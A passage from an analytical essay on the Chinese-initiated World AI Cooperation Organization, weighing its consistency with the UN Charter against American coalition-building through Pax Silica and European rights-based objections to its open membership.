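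The best textual support for the Charter argument is Article 52, although it does not apply to WAICO, which is neither a regional nor a security body. The article allows regional bodies to deal with peace and security as long as they and their activities are "consistent with the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations". It sets no condition about who founds them. The Charter's drafters therefore judged at least one class of outside organisation by its consistency with the Charter, not by who founded it. Because their test also covers activities, a good founding text is not enough to meet it.

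Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail if they conflict with its obligations under another treaty. Suppose WAICO's Council required members to sell each other AI chips, and the Security Council then imposed a binding ban on selling such chips to one of them. The members would have to obey the ban.

Article 103 would help little in the disputes that are likely to arise. If WAICO adopted a testing guideline that contradicted UNESCO's Recommendation or a summary of the Global Dialogue, it would not decide between them, because neither UN text creates an obligation under the Charter. Nearly everything else the UN has produced on AI is also non-binding. Human rights are a partial exception. In Articles 55 and 56, members pledge to act with the UN to promote universal respect for human rights, and that pledge prevails over other treaties, though lawyers disagree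 about how specific a duty it creates.

International law has no general rule that ranks the UN's AI bodies above WAICO. *Fragmentation of International Law?*, Koskenniemi and Leino's study of judges' worries about the spread of international courts, found that international law has always lacked a clear hierarchy of norms and institutions. It saw a greater problem in how new institutions used international law to further new interests. By this reasoning, WAICO's position outside the UN is unremarkable, and whose interests it serves when it invokes the Charter matters more.

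### Legal routes into the UN

An organisation that starts outside the UN can later become one of its specialised agencies. Article 57 of the Charter describes these as bodies that governments create by treaty and that have wide international responsibilities in economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related fields. Under Article 63, the UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states, can negotiate an agreement with such an agency, but the General Assembly must approve the agreement. The Council can then consult the agency and send it recommendations. WAICO is a treaty organisation with a broad economic and social subject, so it could plausibly qualify.

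Looser links are also available, and WAICO could have more than one of them.

| Link | Who must agree | What it involves | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agency | WAICO, the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly | Regular reports to the UN; the Assembly examines the agency's administrative budget and may make recommendations | UNESCO, ITU |
| Relationship agreement without agency status | WAICO and the General Assembly | Terms vary; usually exchange of information and attendance at each other's meetings, sometimes annual reports | IAEA |
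| Observer status in the General Assembly | The General Assembly | The right to attend and speak, without a vote | OECD, Council of Europe |
| Working arrangement with a UN office or agency | WAICO and that office or agency | Joint projects or shared research on one subject | OECD and the UN on AI assessments |

In September 2024, the OECD and the UN announced that they would work together on regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities, according to Jiang and a co-author. The arrangement shows how an outside body can contribute to the UN's work without becoming part of it.

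Observer status is the weakest evidence here. Since 1994 the General Assembly has reserved it for states and for intergovernmental organisations whose work covers matters of interest to the Assembly, regardless of who founded them. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group that China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001, has been an observer since 2004. This fits the claim that the initiator does not matter to the UN. But the Assembly admits organisations that overlap with the UN's work as readily as those that add to it, so WAICO's admission would not show which kind it was.

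A relationship agreement could do more if, for example, it committed WAICO to send draft guidelines to the ITU or UNESCO before its Council votes, or to report each year to the Global Dialogue. The July conference statement promised only to "explore appropriate forms of cooperation" with other organisations.

WAICO would also have to decide which part of the UN to work with. A UN report of July 2025 counted 729 AI projects, 79% more than a year earlier, across 53 UN entities. Jiang and the co-author warn of overlapping mandates and even competition within the UN. An organisation could contribute to one UN office's work while duplicating another's.

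### What Guterres said in Shanghai

Supporters of WAICO often cite Guterres, whose presence at the signing seemed to give it the UN's approval. The UN's text of his speech the next day, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), mentions the organisation in one sentence. He called Xi's 2023 initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and WAICO "its natural development".

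He then turned to the Global Digital Compact and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, which "has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance". In the UN's automatic transcript of the speech as he delivered it, *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, the table "is now being built", but in both versions he was referring to the UN's forum.

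Xinhua quoted the remark about WAICO and the line about a seat at the table but left out the sentence on the Global Dialogue, so its readers could easily have thought the line referred to WAICO. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reported on the Global Dialogue and did not mention WAICO.

Guterres welcomed WAICO in Shanghai but did not endorse it. He attended the signing and spoke kindly of its origins, but he did not say, for example, that its rules were compatible with the UN's, or call on governments to join. He asked the audience for "full support" for two other projects. One was a UN-supported network of centres for building AI capacity, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. The other was a Global Fund for AI, on which he would soon present recommendations. Both would overlap with WAICO's planned work, so how the three divide that work will be a practical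 test of whether WAICO complements the UN.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs goes further in its account of his private meeting with Wang. It says Guterres spoke highly of the initiative to establish WAICO and said that the UN stood ready to support it "in playing an important role". Those words, if he used them, came close to an endorsement, but they are one government's paraphrase, and his published speech contains no such promise. The UN's short summary of his meeting with Xi on the same day, *CHINA / GUTERRES XI JINPING* (2026), mentions AI among the topics but not WAICO.

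Even an explicit endorsement would have had limited legal effect. A Secretary-General can direct UN staff to cooperate with an outside body, but only the member states can approve a specialised agency or grant observer status. Guterres's successor also won't have to share his opinion.

His speech does support one part of the Charter argument. He asked for governance that was "inclusive, networked, and anchored in international law". The UN uses "networked" to mean cooperation among existing global and regional institutions, which implies a role for many organisations. He immediately added that "human rights must be protected", which is a condition on what those organisations do.

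### How much a pledge to the Charter proves

All 193 UN members have already accepted the Charter, so when some of them set up another organisation and promise to respect the Charter, they take on no new duty. Rivals make the same promise. NATO's founders reaffirmed their faith in the Charter's purposes and principles in 1949, and the Soviet Union and its allies invoked them in the Warsaw Pact in 1955, but the two alliances spent the next three decades preparing for war with each other.

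A pledge to follow the UN Charter is evidence that a new organisation will complement the UN only if an organisation that meant to compete with the UN would be less likely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks the new organisation is equally likely to be a complement or a rival, and that 95 in 100 complements and 90 in 100 rivals would make the pledge. The pledge should then raise the observer's probability of a complement from 50% to 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%.

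A clause stating that UN texts prevail over the organisation's own would be much stronger evidence that it complements the UN than the Charter pledge in WAICO's treaty. If complements and rivals are equally likely at the outset, and 10 in 100 complements but only 1 in 100 rivals would accept such a clause, its presence would raise the probability that the organisation is a complement from 50% to 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%. Its absence would lower that probability only to 90/(90 + 99), or about 48%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the pledge should offer little reassurance and why the lack of a clause giving the UN precedence should cause little alarm.

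Defenders can reply that the pledge is still useful. WAICO will be a legal person separate from its members and is not a party to the Charter. Writing the Charter into its treaty gives a member grounds to object that a Council decision exceeds the organisation's purposes. Because the treaty creates no court, the objecting government would have to persuade the other members or leave, but it could appeal to a standard they had all signed. Defenders can also point out that, besides the pledge, their argument rests equally on open membership and on feeding work into the UN, both of which require an organisation to give up some control.

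### Sovereignty and human rights

The Charter protects the sovereign equality of states and also commits them to promoting human rights. A government can emphasise either one and still cite the Charter accurately.

The American draft that became Resolution 78/265 in March 2024 reaffirmed international law, in particular the Charter, and then recalled the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 conference statement lists WAICO's principles as the Charter's purposes and principles, followed by respect for sovereignty and for the diversity of civilisations. When Xi met Guterres that week, he spoke of honouring the Charter's purposes and respecting every country's sovereignty and territorial integrity. His remarks, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Meets with United Nations Secretary General António Guterres* (2026), do not mention human rights.

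Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure this difference. They scored fifteen AI institutions and texts on how much weight each gives to various principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined the scores in a single index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2.0, UNESCO's Recommendation +1.0 and the Council of Europe's convention −1.5. The UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel, scored together as one case, received 0. Organisations that all say they are loyal to the Charter can therefore have quite different priorities.

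The index scores WAICO on China's proposal rather than the treaty, because the study dates from June 2026. A positive score does not in itself indicate hostility to human rights, since an institution that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1. Guey and colleagues read WAICO as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states found a new institution to challenge the rules of an existing one. But the institutions furthest from WAICO on their scale are Western-led groups and the EU's AI Act. WAICO could challenge the rules of the OECD or the Council of Europe without challenging the UN's.

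Defenders' second answer is that sovereignty protects weak states as well as repressive ones. China's Global AI Governance Initiative asks anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and opposes using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in a country's internal affairs. A small country buying software through WAICO's matching platform could hold Chinese suppliers to these principles. The Initiative is vaguer about individual rights. It calls for respecting the "rights and interests of humanity" (*renlei quanyi*), where the usual Chinese term for human rights is *renquan*.

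The sovereignty reading does not make WAICO inconsistent with the Charter as long as its members also keep their human rights commitments. But under that reading, saying that WAICO "follows the Charter" is not enough to support the argument. European and other rights-based institutions make a much stronger version of this objection.

### The initiator's money, staff, city and agenda

Chinese officials treat the initiator as relevant. Xi called the founding of WAICO "a major move by China", and Ma said that China would "leverage WAICO" to coordinate countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards, and would use Shanghai's "first mover advantage". Four days after the proposal, CGTN (2025) published a commentary insisting that WAICO was "not just a Chinese initiative". That will be true if other members come to share control of it.

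Money is one way an initiator can keep control. If China paid for most of WAICO's work through gifts on top of its assessed share, other members would hesitate to vote against it for fear of losing the programmes it funds. Defenders can answer that any dominant donor would pose this problem, whether or not it had proposed the organisation. Published accounts would show how large China's share was and whether its gifts came with conditions.

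WAICO's Secretariat can matter as much as its budget, because its staff draft the papers that governments vote on. Officials on loan from one country's ministries may keep that country's habits and loyalties. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, and Article 101 calls for recruitment on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Outsiders could check WAICO's staff rules and the nationalities of its senior officials against these two articles.

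A host government decides who can enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. WAICO's members could reduce the risk of such refusals with a headquarters agreement that guaranteed entry for every delegation and observer, including those from governments on bad terms with China. They could also hold some meetings elsewhere.

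China will probably have the most influence at first over WAICO's agenda. At the July conference, Xi promised other developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional and other groupings, including ASEAN and the African Union, and help for 30 countries in using MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. China Today lists these as China's own commitments. If WAICO's first work programme largely repeated them, it would look like an instrument of Chinese aid policy. It would look less like one if the Council amended or rejected Chinese proposals, or adopted programmes designed by other members.

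In each case, the defenders answer that the harm comes from who controls an organisation, which outsiders can check, and not from who started it. The UN's history supports them. The United States helped to found the UN, hosts it and has the largest assessed share of its regular budget, and it still lost the General Assembly vote of August 2025 on the Commonwealth of Independent States. But American arrears have repeatedly forced the UN to cut spending, so a founder can lose votes and still have a good deal of power through its money.

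This answer is right about what causes the harm, but it underrates origin as evidence. A government that designs an organisation, recruits its members and provides its headquarters usually controls much of what it does in its early years. Until WAICO publishes accounts, staff lists and Council decisions, it is reasonable to expect Chinese control because China created it. Once that information is available, knowing who proposed WAICO will add little.

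Even if the initiator gives up control, an organisation's origin can also split a field because of how other governments react to it. If the United States and its allies refused to join any AI organisation that China had proposed, WAICO's members would form one camp and the refusers another, however fair its rules were. Defenders could reasonably blame the refusers, but the field would still have split. The premise that an organisation affects others only through its purposes, rules and links is therefore incomplete.

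Some governments have so far supported AI projects from both Washington and Beijing. Brazil, Serbia, South Africa and Uzbekistan all sponsored the American draft resolution of 2024. Magliveras counts the first three among WAICO's signatories, and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, lists Uzbekistan. How long these governments can go on supporting both depends partly on how the United States treats WAICO.

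## The American case: no central authority, and coalitions of partners

The US government opposed the UN's new AI bodies before it had to respond to WAICO. It holds that no international organisation should have authority over AI. Instead, it offers other countries American technology and membership in coalitions it leads.

### Statements and votes at the UN

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue four weeks earlier. The quotation comes from the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu, who spoke for China immediately before Kratsios,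 had mentioned China's proposal for a global AI organisation, but Kratsios did not respond to the proposal or name China.

The United States let Resolution 79/325 pass by consensus in August 2025. But when the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the Panel's 40 members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel and objected only to the expert Russia had nominated. The Republic reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

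The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The word "regulate" is hard to defend, since neither body can make rules. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, had already made that point in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

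The objection makes more sense if it is about what the UN bodies could become. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that governments could use the coming review of the Global Digital Compact to start work on a legal instrument for AI. A government that opposes such an instrument therefore has a reason to object early.

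The United States kept a low profile at the UN's AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026. It sent an assistant-secretary-level official from the Commerce Department, and a White House official spoke at a session the next day, according to Guancha, a Chinese news site relaying a report by the *Christian Science Monitor*. Linda Bonyo, the founder of a Kenyan legal organisation, said that online meetings used to take place in the East African afternoon so that Americans could attend, but now take place in the morning, which is easier for China.

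The United States still accepts some kinds of cooperation. An ITU official told the same newspaper that Washington had approved the agency's new working group on standards for AI agents, although it had not joined. In June 2026 a senior State Department official said that the administration opposed frameworks from international governing bodies but was discussing "real-world harms" with allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, President Trump offered to lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system. So the administration will cooperate on a specific danger if it can choose the partners and the method.

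### Why Washington rejects a central authority

Kratsios explained the reasoning more fully in New Delhi in February 2026, in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Large companies can pay for lawyers and testers more easily than start-ups can. He accused the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" and compared AI to nuclear power, which he believes the world left unused for decades.

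He also said that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve particular people. This is a good argument against binding global rules. Countries that set their own rules can compare results and avoid a rule that worked badly elsewhere, but they have nothing to compare if the same rule binds them all.

The administration is less tolerant of differing rules at home. Kratsios told the same audience that American companies needed regulatory certainty, and he backed a national framework for AI. Two months earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies. A company that sells in fifty countries has a similar problem. The administration can reply that Americans elect Congress, whereas no electorate can remove a majority in the General Assembly. That is a reason to deny the UN binding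 power, but not to oppose a forum that only shares tests or advice.

The worry about rivals appears in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also criticises international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. It recommends that American officials use their positions there to counter authoritarian influence. Sending few senior people to Geneva fits badly with that recommendation, because it leaves China more room to set the agenda.

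Kratsios also thinks that centralised control in the name of safety makes abuses of AI such as censorship more likely. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hostile governments had used AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. If an international body agreed that AI systems must not endanger "social stability", a government that wanted a chatbot to suppress criticism could claim to be applying an international standard. WAICO's emphasis on sovereignty makes this a reasonable concern, although its Council cannot adopt any standards until the treaty is in force.

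### American AI for export

The administration's alternative begins with selling American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. A few weeks later, in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), Kratsios told Pacific governments that he hoped AI would be a tool of "bilateral diplomacy". Under this approach each country deals directly with Washington and American companies, with no organisation in between.

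In New Delhi he added several programmes to support these exports:

- The National Champions Initiative would fit partner countries' own technology companies into American systems.
- The AI Agent Standards Initiative would help industry write standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.
- American development and export-credit agencies, along with a new World Bank fund, would help developing countries pay for American AI.
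- The Tech Prosperity Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps, would send technical volunteers to help public services use it.

A health ministry seeking software and training could turn either to these programmes or to WAICO's matching platform. Washington therefore competes with WAICO on capacity-building more directly than the UN's new bodies do. The World Bank is also a UN specialised agency, though it runs its own affairs. The administration is evidently willing to work through an international organisation that helps countries buy American technology.

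Kratsios promised that the United States would work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". But, as the CSIS analysis *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out, the executive order's stated aim is the worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. Exports can therefore spread rules without a treaty, which is what critics of WAICO fear from Chinese suppliers. The administration does not mind common rules that result from the success of American products, but it objects to governments negotiating them in an international body.

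### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led grouping that coordinates the supply of what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025 (Hudson Institute, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January, and India signed in February, on the last day of the New Delhi summit (Bhandari, 2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026).

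The declaration is not binding. According to The Tribune, the State Department described its aims as reducing "coercive dependencies", protecting the materials and capabilities that AI relies on, and enabling "aligned nations" to deploy the technology at scale. China Money Network's *United States Urges Countries to Choose Sides in Global AI Race* (2026) explains that in practice this means joint investment projects and coordinated export controls. If Japan and the United States both restrict a chipmaking tool, for example, a Chinese buyer cannot avoid one country's restrictions by ordering from the other.

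At the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," he said, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He rejected the idea that a country should build every layer of its technology at home and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. The State Department later published the list of signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, and ITIF counted 35 by August.

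The 35 governments that signed a common approach to regulation are practising a mild form of international AI governance, as the OECD's members did with their principles. The administration can correctly say that its signatories gave up no authority, but that is also largely true of the governments that take part in the Global Dialogue.

Pax Silica does not require its members to be democracies. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have joined, though their governments restrict the press and political opposition. Their membership weakens the American complaint that WAICO could legitimise state control of information. Washington's best answer is that a supply-chain agreement does not endorse its members' censorship laws, but WAICO's members could make the same argument about a platform for buying medical software.

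The grouping's plans have recently become more concrete. By early December 2026 the United States and nine partners had signed a San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The plans include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but their financing is still unclear. Even fully financed, the fund would be tiny beside the nearly $700 billion that, according to Kratsios, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The American offer depends much more on what companies will sell, and on what terms, than on public money.

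### The draft letter about WAICO

In August 2026, a month after the signing in Shanghai, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter is the most direct American response to WAICO so far. In a passage quoted by ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They warned that governments that signed up to China's framework would probably lose their place in the American coalition.

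A US official argued that a country could not be a credible partner in one AI bloc while taking part in a rival one, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026). The issue arose because Kazakhstan belonged to both. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) reported that the letter was still unsent on 17 August. The letter is therefore better evidence of what officials were considering than of settled policy.

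These objections do not concern the UN, and the United States could hardly object on the UN's behalf. The claim that WAICO weakens the UN's AI bodies is a reason to oppose WAICO only for someone who wants those bodies to succeed, and the United States voted against appointing the Panel and called the Dialogue an overreach. If WAICO drew ministers and money away from Geneva, then by Washington's own reasoning it would be weakening something the UN should never have set up. Nor can Washington consistently object that WAICO is outside the UN, because Pax Silica is too.

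Washington can consistently object to central authority in general or to China's influence. The first objection is weak against the treaty as signed, because WAICO cannot license companies or punish members. Concern about China's influence explains the draft letter much better, because the quoted passages are about trust and the choice of a technology partner. An organisation with the same powers but based in Tokyo would be unlikely to provoke such passages.

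An American official could still make some arguments about the UN without contradiction. In February the American delegate listed human rights among the UN's core missions, so Washington could complain if WAICO adopted guidelines that weakened existing human rights commitments. It could also point out that China calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance while building an organisation elsewhere. American officials can judge China by that standard without sharing it.

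If the State Department sent the letter and enforced it, the United States would do more to create opposed camps than WAICO has done so far. WAICO's membership terms contain no similar condition. A government could join WAICO, keep its place in Pax Silica and attend the Global Dialogue, unless one of the three excluded it.

The demand for exclusivity has a security rationale. A country could buy advanced American chips through Pax Silica and then, through WAICO, agree to run a data centre with a Chinese company. The chips would never leave the country, but the Chinese company could use them to train a model that it could not have trained at home. Washington has good reason to prevent this, but it could do so by setting conditions on who may use the chips, backed by inspections. A ban on WAICO membership also rules out much activity that carries no such risk, such as attending meetings or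 sending engineers on training courses.

### Do export controls divide the field?

Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered on 19 August that China did not want to form camps and that every country had the right to choose its partners. Xinhua reported that Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, had argued similarly at the Global Dialogue six weeks earlier, saying that digital sovereignty includes the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that China issued a position paper on the same theme on 23 July for a UN meeting on cyber security.

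Chinese officials go further and blame American policy for the division. In the Security Council in September 2025, Ma condemned the cutting of supply chains and "high fences around a small yard", an image American officials had used for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. A Chinese research institute contrasts WAICO's open membership with American export controls and small, exclusive groups such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Some of the institute's evidence is unreliable. The institute dates the White House plan *Winning the Race* to July 2026, a year too late, and presents the Hiroshima process as a tool of an administration that has criticised the G7's work on AI.

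An export control stops a sale without itself creating a conflicting rule about AI. It can still divide governance over time, because a company that cannot buy American chips will design its systems around Chinese ones, with different software and different ways of checking for faults. Other countries then have to evaluate two kinds of system, and a standard written for one may not suit the other. Export controls can also make engineers on both sides less willing to share what they know about safety.

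The United States answers that advanced chips have military uses and that free trade in them would help a rival's armed forces. According to China Money Network, US officials want to limit China's access to the resources for building advanced AI and reduce US dependence on China for critical minerals. On this view, the controls are a response to an existing rivalry, and an international forum could not remove the danger because a government could take part and still use the chips for weapons.

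Both governments' records complicate their arguments. China restricts exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and has considered limiting foreign access to its own AI models, as ChinaTechNews reported. In December 2025, four days before the founding of Pax Silica, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China. The administration evidently weighs the military danger against sales rather than ruling out all such trade, so its partners can fairly ask why they may not strike their own balance.

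Despite the controls, Trump and Xi also agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026). In July, Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported plans for consultations that September on the risks of the most advanced models. The controls divide the hardware market, but the case that they prevent cooperation on governance is weaker. A rule that excluded members of WAICO from American coalitions would divide governance much more directly.

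### Disagreement within the United States

The policy has American supporters outside government. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Others think he misjudged the alternatives. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that if the UN's efforts fail, governance will be left to exclusive clubs and incompatible national policies, and powerful states will compete to spread rules that lock in their own advantages. In effect, Oweke expects the world Kratsios recommends to be more fragmented and to give smaller countries little say.

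Kratsios and Oweke disagree about whether governments will converge without a common forum. Kratsios expects them to adopt the best technology and adapt it locally. Oweke points to more than eighty countries already developing strategies or laws from different starting points, and doubts that responsibility will be clear when an AI system causes harm across a border. Neither has much direct evidence. Kratsios's account works better for products, whose buyers can compare prices and performance, than for harms to people in a country that had no part in the purchase.

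Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* argues that effective global governance of AI is a remote prospect while the United States, one of the two leading AI countries, rejects the idea. Axios (2025) pointed to a risk for Americans themselves, whose government may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster. Bilateral talks with China could fill part of that gap, but they would exclude other countries that an accident might affect.

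President Biden took a different view of the UN from Trump's. Under him, the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and in December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on the subject. Britain's delegate, James Kariuki, thanked the Americans there for their "international leadership" in AI governance (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Biden's officials could have argued, without contradicting themselves, that a Chinese-led organisation threatened the UN's work. But they also tightened chip controls on China and kept it out of the first network of AI safety institutes, so American support for the UN has not always meant fewer barriers between the two countries.

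## The European and rights-based case: shared values before open membership

European governments supported the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, so they, unlike the Trump administration, can consistently object to WAICO on the UN's behalf. The EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD and like-minded governments hold that rules on AI are worth little unless the states that adopt them also accept human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On this view, an organisation that admits members without conditions may weaken standards governments have already agreed elsewhere.

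### What the institutions ask of their members

Values-gated membership is a rule or practice of admitting only states that share stated values. The Council of Europe has the strictest version. Its 1949 Statute requires every member to accept the rule of law and protect the human rights of everyone within its jurisdiction. The other members can expel a state that seriously violates these duties, and they expelled Russia in March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine.

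The EU admits only European states that respect its founding values, which include democracy and human rights. Its treaties also require it to seek partnerships with countries and international organisations that share those values, and to promote solutions to common problems within the UN. The OECD relies more on practice than on treaty rules. Its members call themselves like-minded, and they examine an applicant's democratic institutions and legal system before admitting it. Under the OECD's AI principles, everyone who develops or runs an AI system should respect human rights and democratic values.

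These conditions have a practical purpose, because a government that controls the press and the courts can sign a rule and ignore it with few consequences. Suppose a government agrees that its police may use face recognition only to find people suspected of serious crimes. If the police then use it on a crowd of protesters, someone has to discover this and either publish it or sue and win before a judge whom the government cannot dismiss.

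This reasoning is strongest for rules that protect people from their own government and applies less well to technical work. Engineers can measure how often a medical chatbot gives wrong answers in Swahili under any political system, and a training course for civil servants does not depend on an independent judiciary. The argument therefore applies mainly to WAICO's role in aligning governance rules and technical standards, and much less to its matching platform.

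European governments do not insist on a values test everywhere. They sit with China in UNESCO and the ITU, and they accepted a Global Dialogue open to every UN member. UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics includes human rights, and China accepted it along with everyone else. The more defensible version of the European position requires an organisation to have either a condition of entry or a strong commitment to human rights in its rules. The objection to WAICO is that it has no condition of entry and, at best, a weak commitment to human rights.

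### Europe's response to WAICO

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 23 October 2026 that the EU had received no formal invitation to join WAICO, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). His answer concerned only procedure. The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo (2026) relayed a report from the same week by Rapporteur, a Brussels news site, which cited unnamed sources as saying that China had proposed membership to the Commission and that the Commission had then briefed national experts. The two accounts can both be true if China made an informal approach. In any case, the EU could not accept full membership, because WAICO's treaty admits only states.

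According to Rapporteur, no EU country had joined by then. Hárs (2026), an international lawyer in Budapest, welcomed this in the commentary *WAICO emerges* as a sign of the bloc "standing by common values and norms". But absence alone doesn't show why a government stayed away, since other reasons, such as American pressure or little need for WAICO's training, could also explain it.

The EU has also joined Pax Silica, a group that has no values test. The Commission signed its declaration on the EU's behalf on 25 June, alongside governments that restrict the press and political opposition. It would argue that Pax Silica deals with supply chains and not with the rights of people who use AI. That distinction became harder to maintain in November, when the United States proposed widening the group into an economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence"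 and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The reported objections did not concern human rights, but they suggest that European governments want to protect their own rules from Washington as well as from Beijing.

The EU's behaviour therefore suggests that it is willing to work with governments that don't share its values, but thinks they should not write the rules on rights.

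### The human rights objection

Campaigners and scholars have been more direct than the Commission. Writing before the treaty was public, Hárs observed that none of the early statements about WAICO discussed human rights. They did refer to the safe use of AI, but he thought only "logical acrobatics" could turn that into a commitment to human rights. The purposes and functions that Magliveras later set out do not mention human rights either, although the treaty's commitment to the UN Charter brings them in indirectly.

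Michael Caster heads the China programme at ARTICLE 19, which defends freedom of expression. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a research institute in Bratislava, he argues that China's idea of multilateral cooperation rests on cyber sovereignty, by which he means a model of digital governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". He adds that China prefers UN processes run by governments to the Internet Governance Forum, where companies, engineers and campaigners also take part. If government-run processes displaced forums like this one, a campaigner who wanted to challenge a government's use of face recognition would have fewer places to speak.

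China describes sovereignty as protection for weaker countries. On 26 October its Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that every country had the right to develop AI independently, on a path suited to its "national conditions and practical needs" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, 2026). He also invited more countries to join WAICO. The EU uses similar language about itself. In June the Commission proposed what it called a technology sovereignty package, covering chips, cloud computing and AI, to strengthen European industry. China and the EU disagree over whether a government may also invoke sovereignty to reject outside criticism of how it treats its citizens.

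Serbia worries Caster most because a European founder gives WAICO legitimacy. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reports that the Serbian government approved the negotiation and conclusion of the WAICO agreement on 25 June 2026, the day the Commission signed Pax Silica. The government said that membership would help scientific cooperation and joint research. Serbia is a candidate for EU membership and belongs to the Council of Europe, and Caster calls its decision a "wake-up call". Signing did not release Serbia from the European Convention on Human Rights, so its citizens can still take the government to the court in Strasbourg.

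### How thinner norms could spread

Caster does not expect WAICO to replace existing institutions. He thinks it could make China's approach to AI seem normal, after which its members would promote that approach in forums with more influence. An invented case shows how this might work:

1. WAICO's Council adopts a guideline for AI systems that decide welfare claims. It covers accuracy and cyber security but gives claimants no right to an explanation or an appeal.
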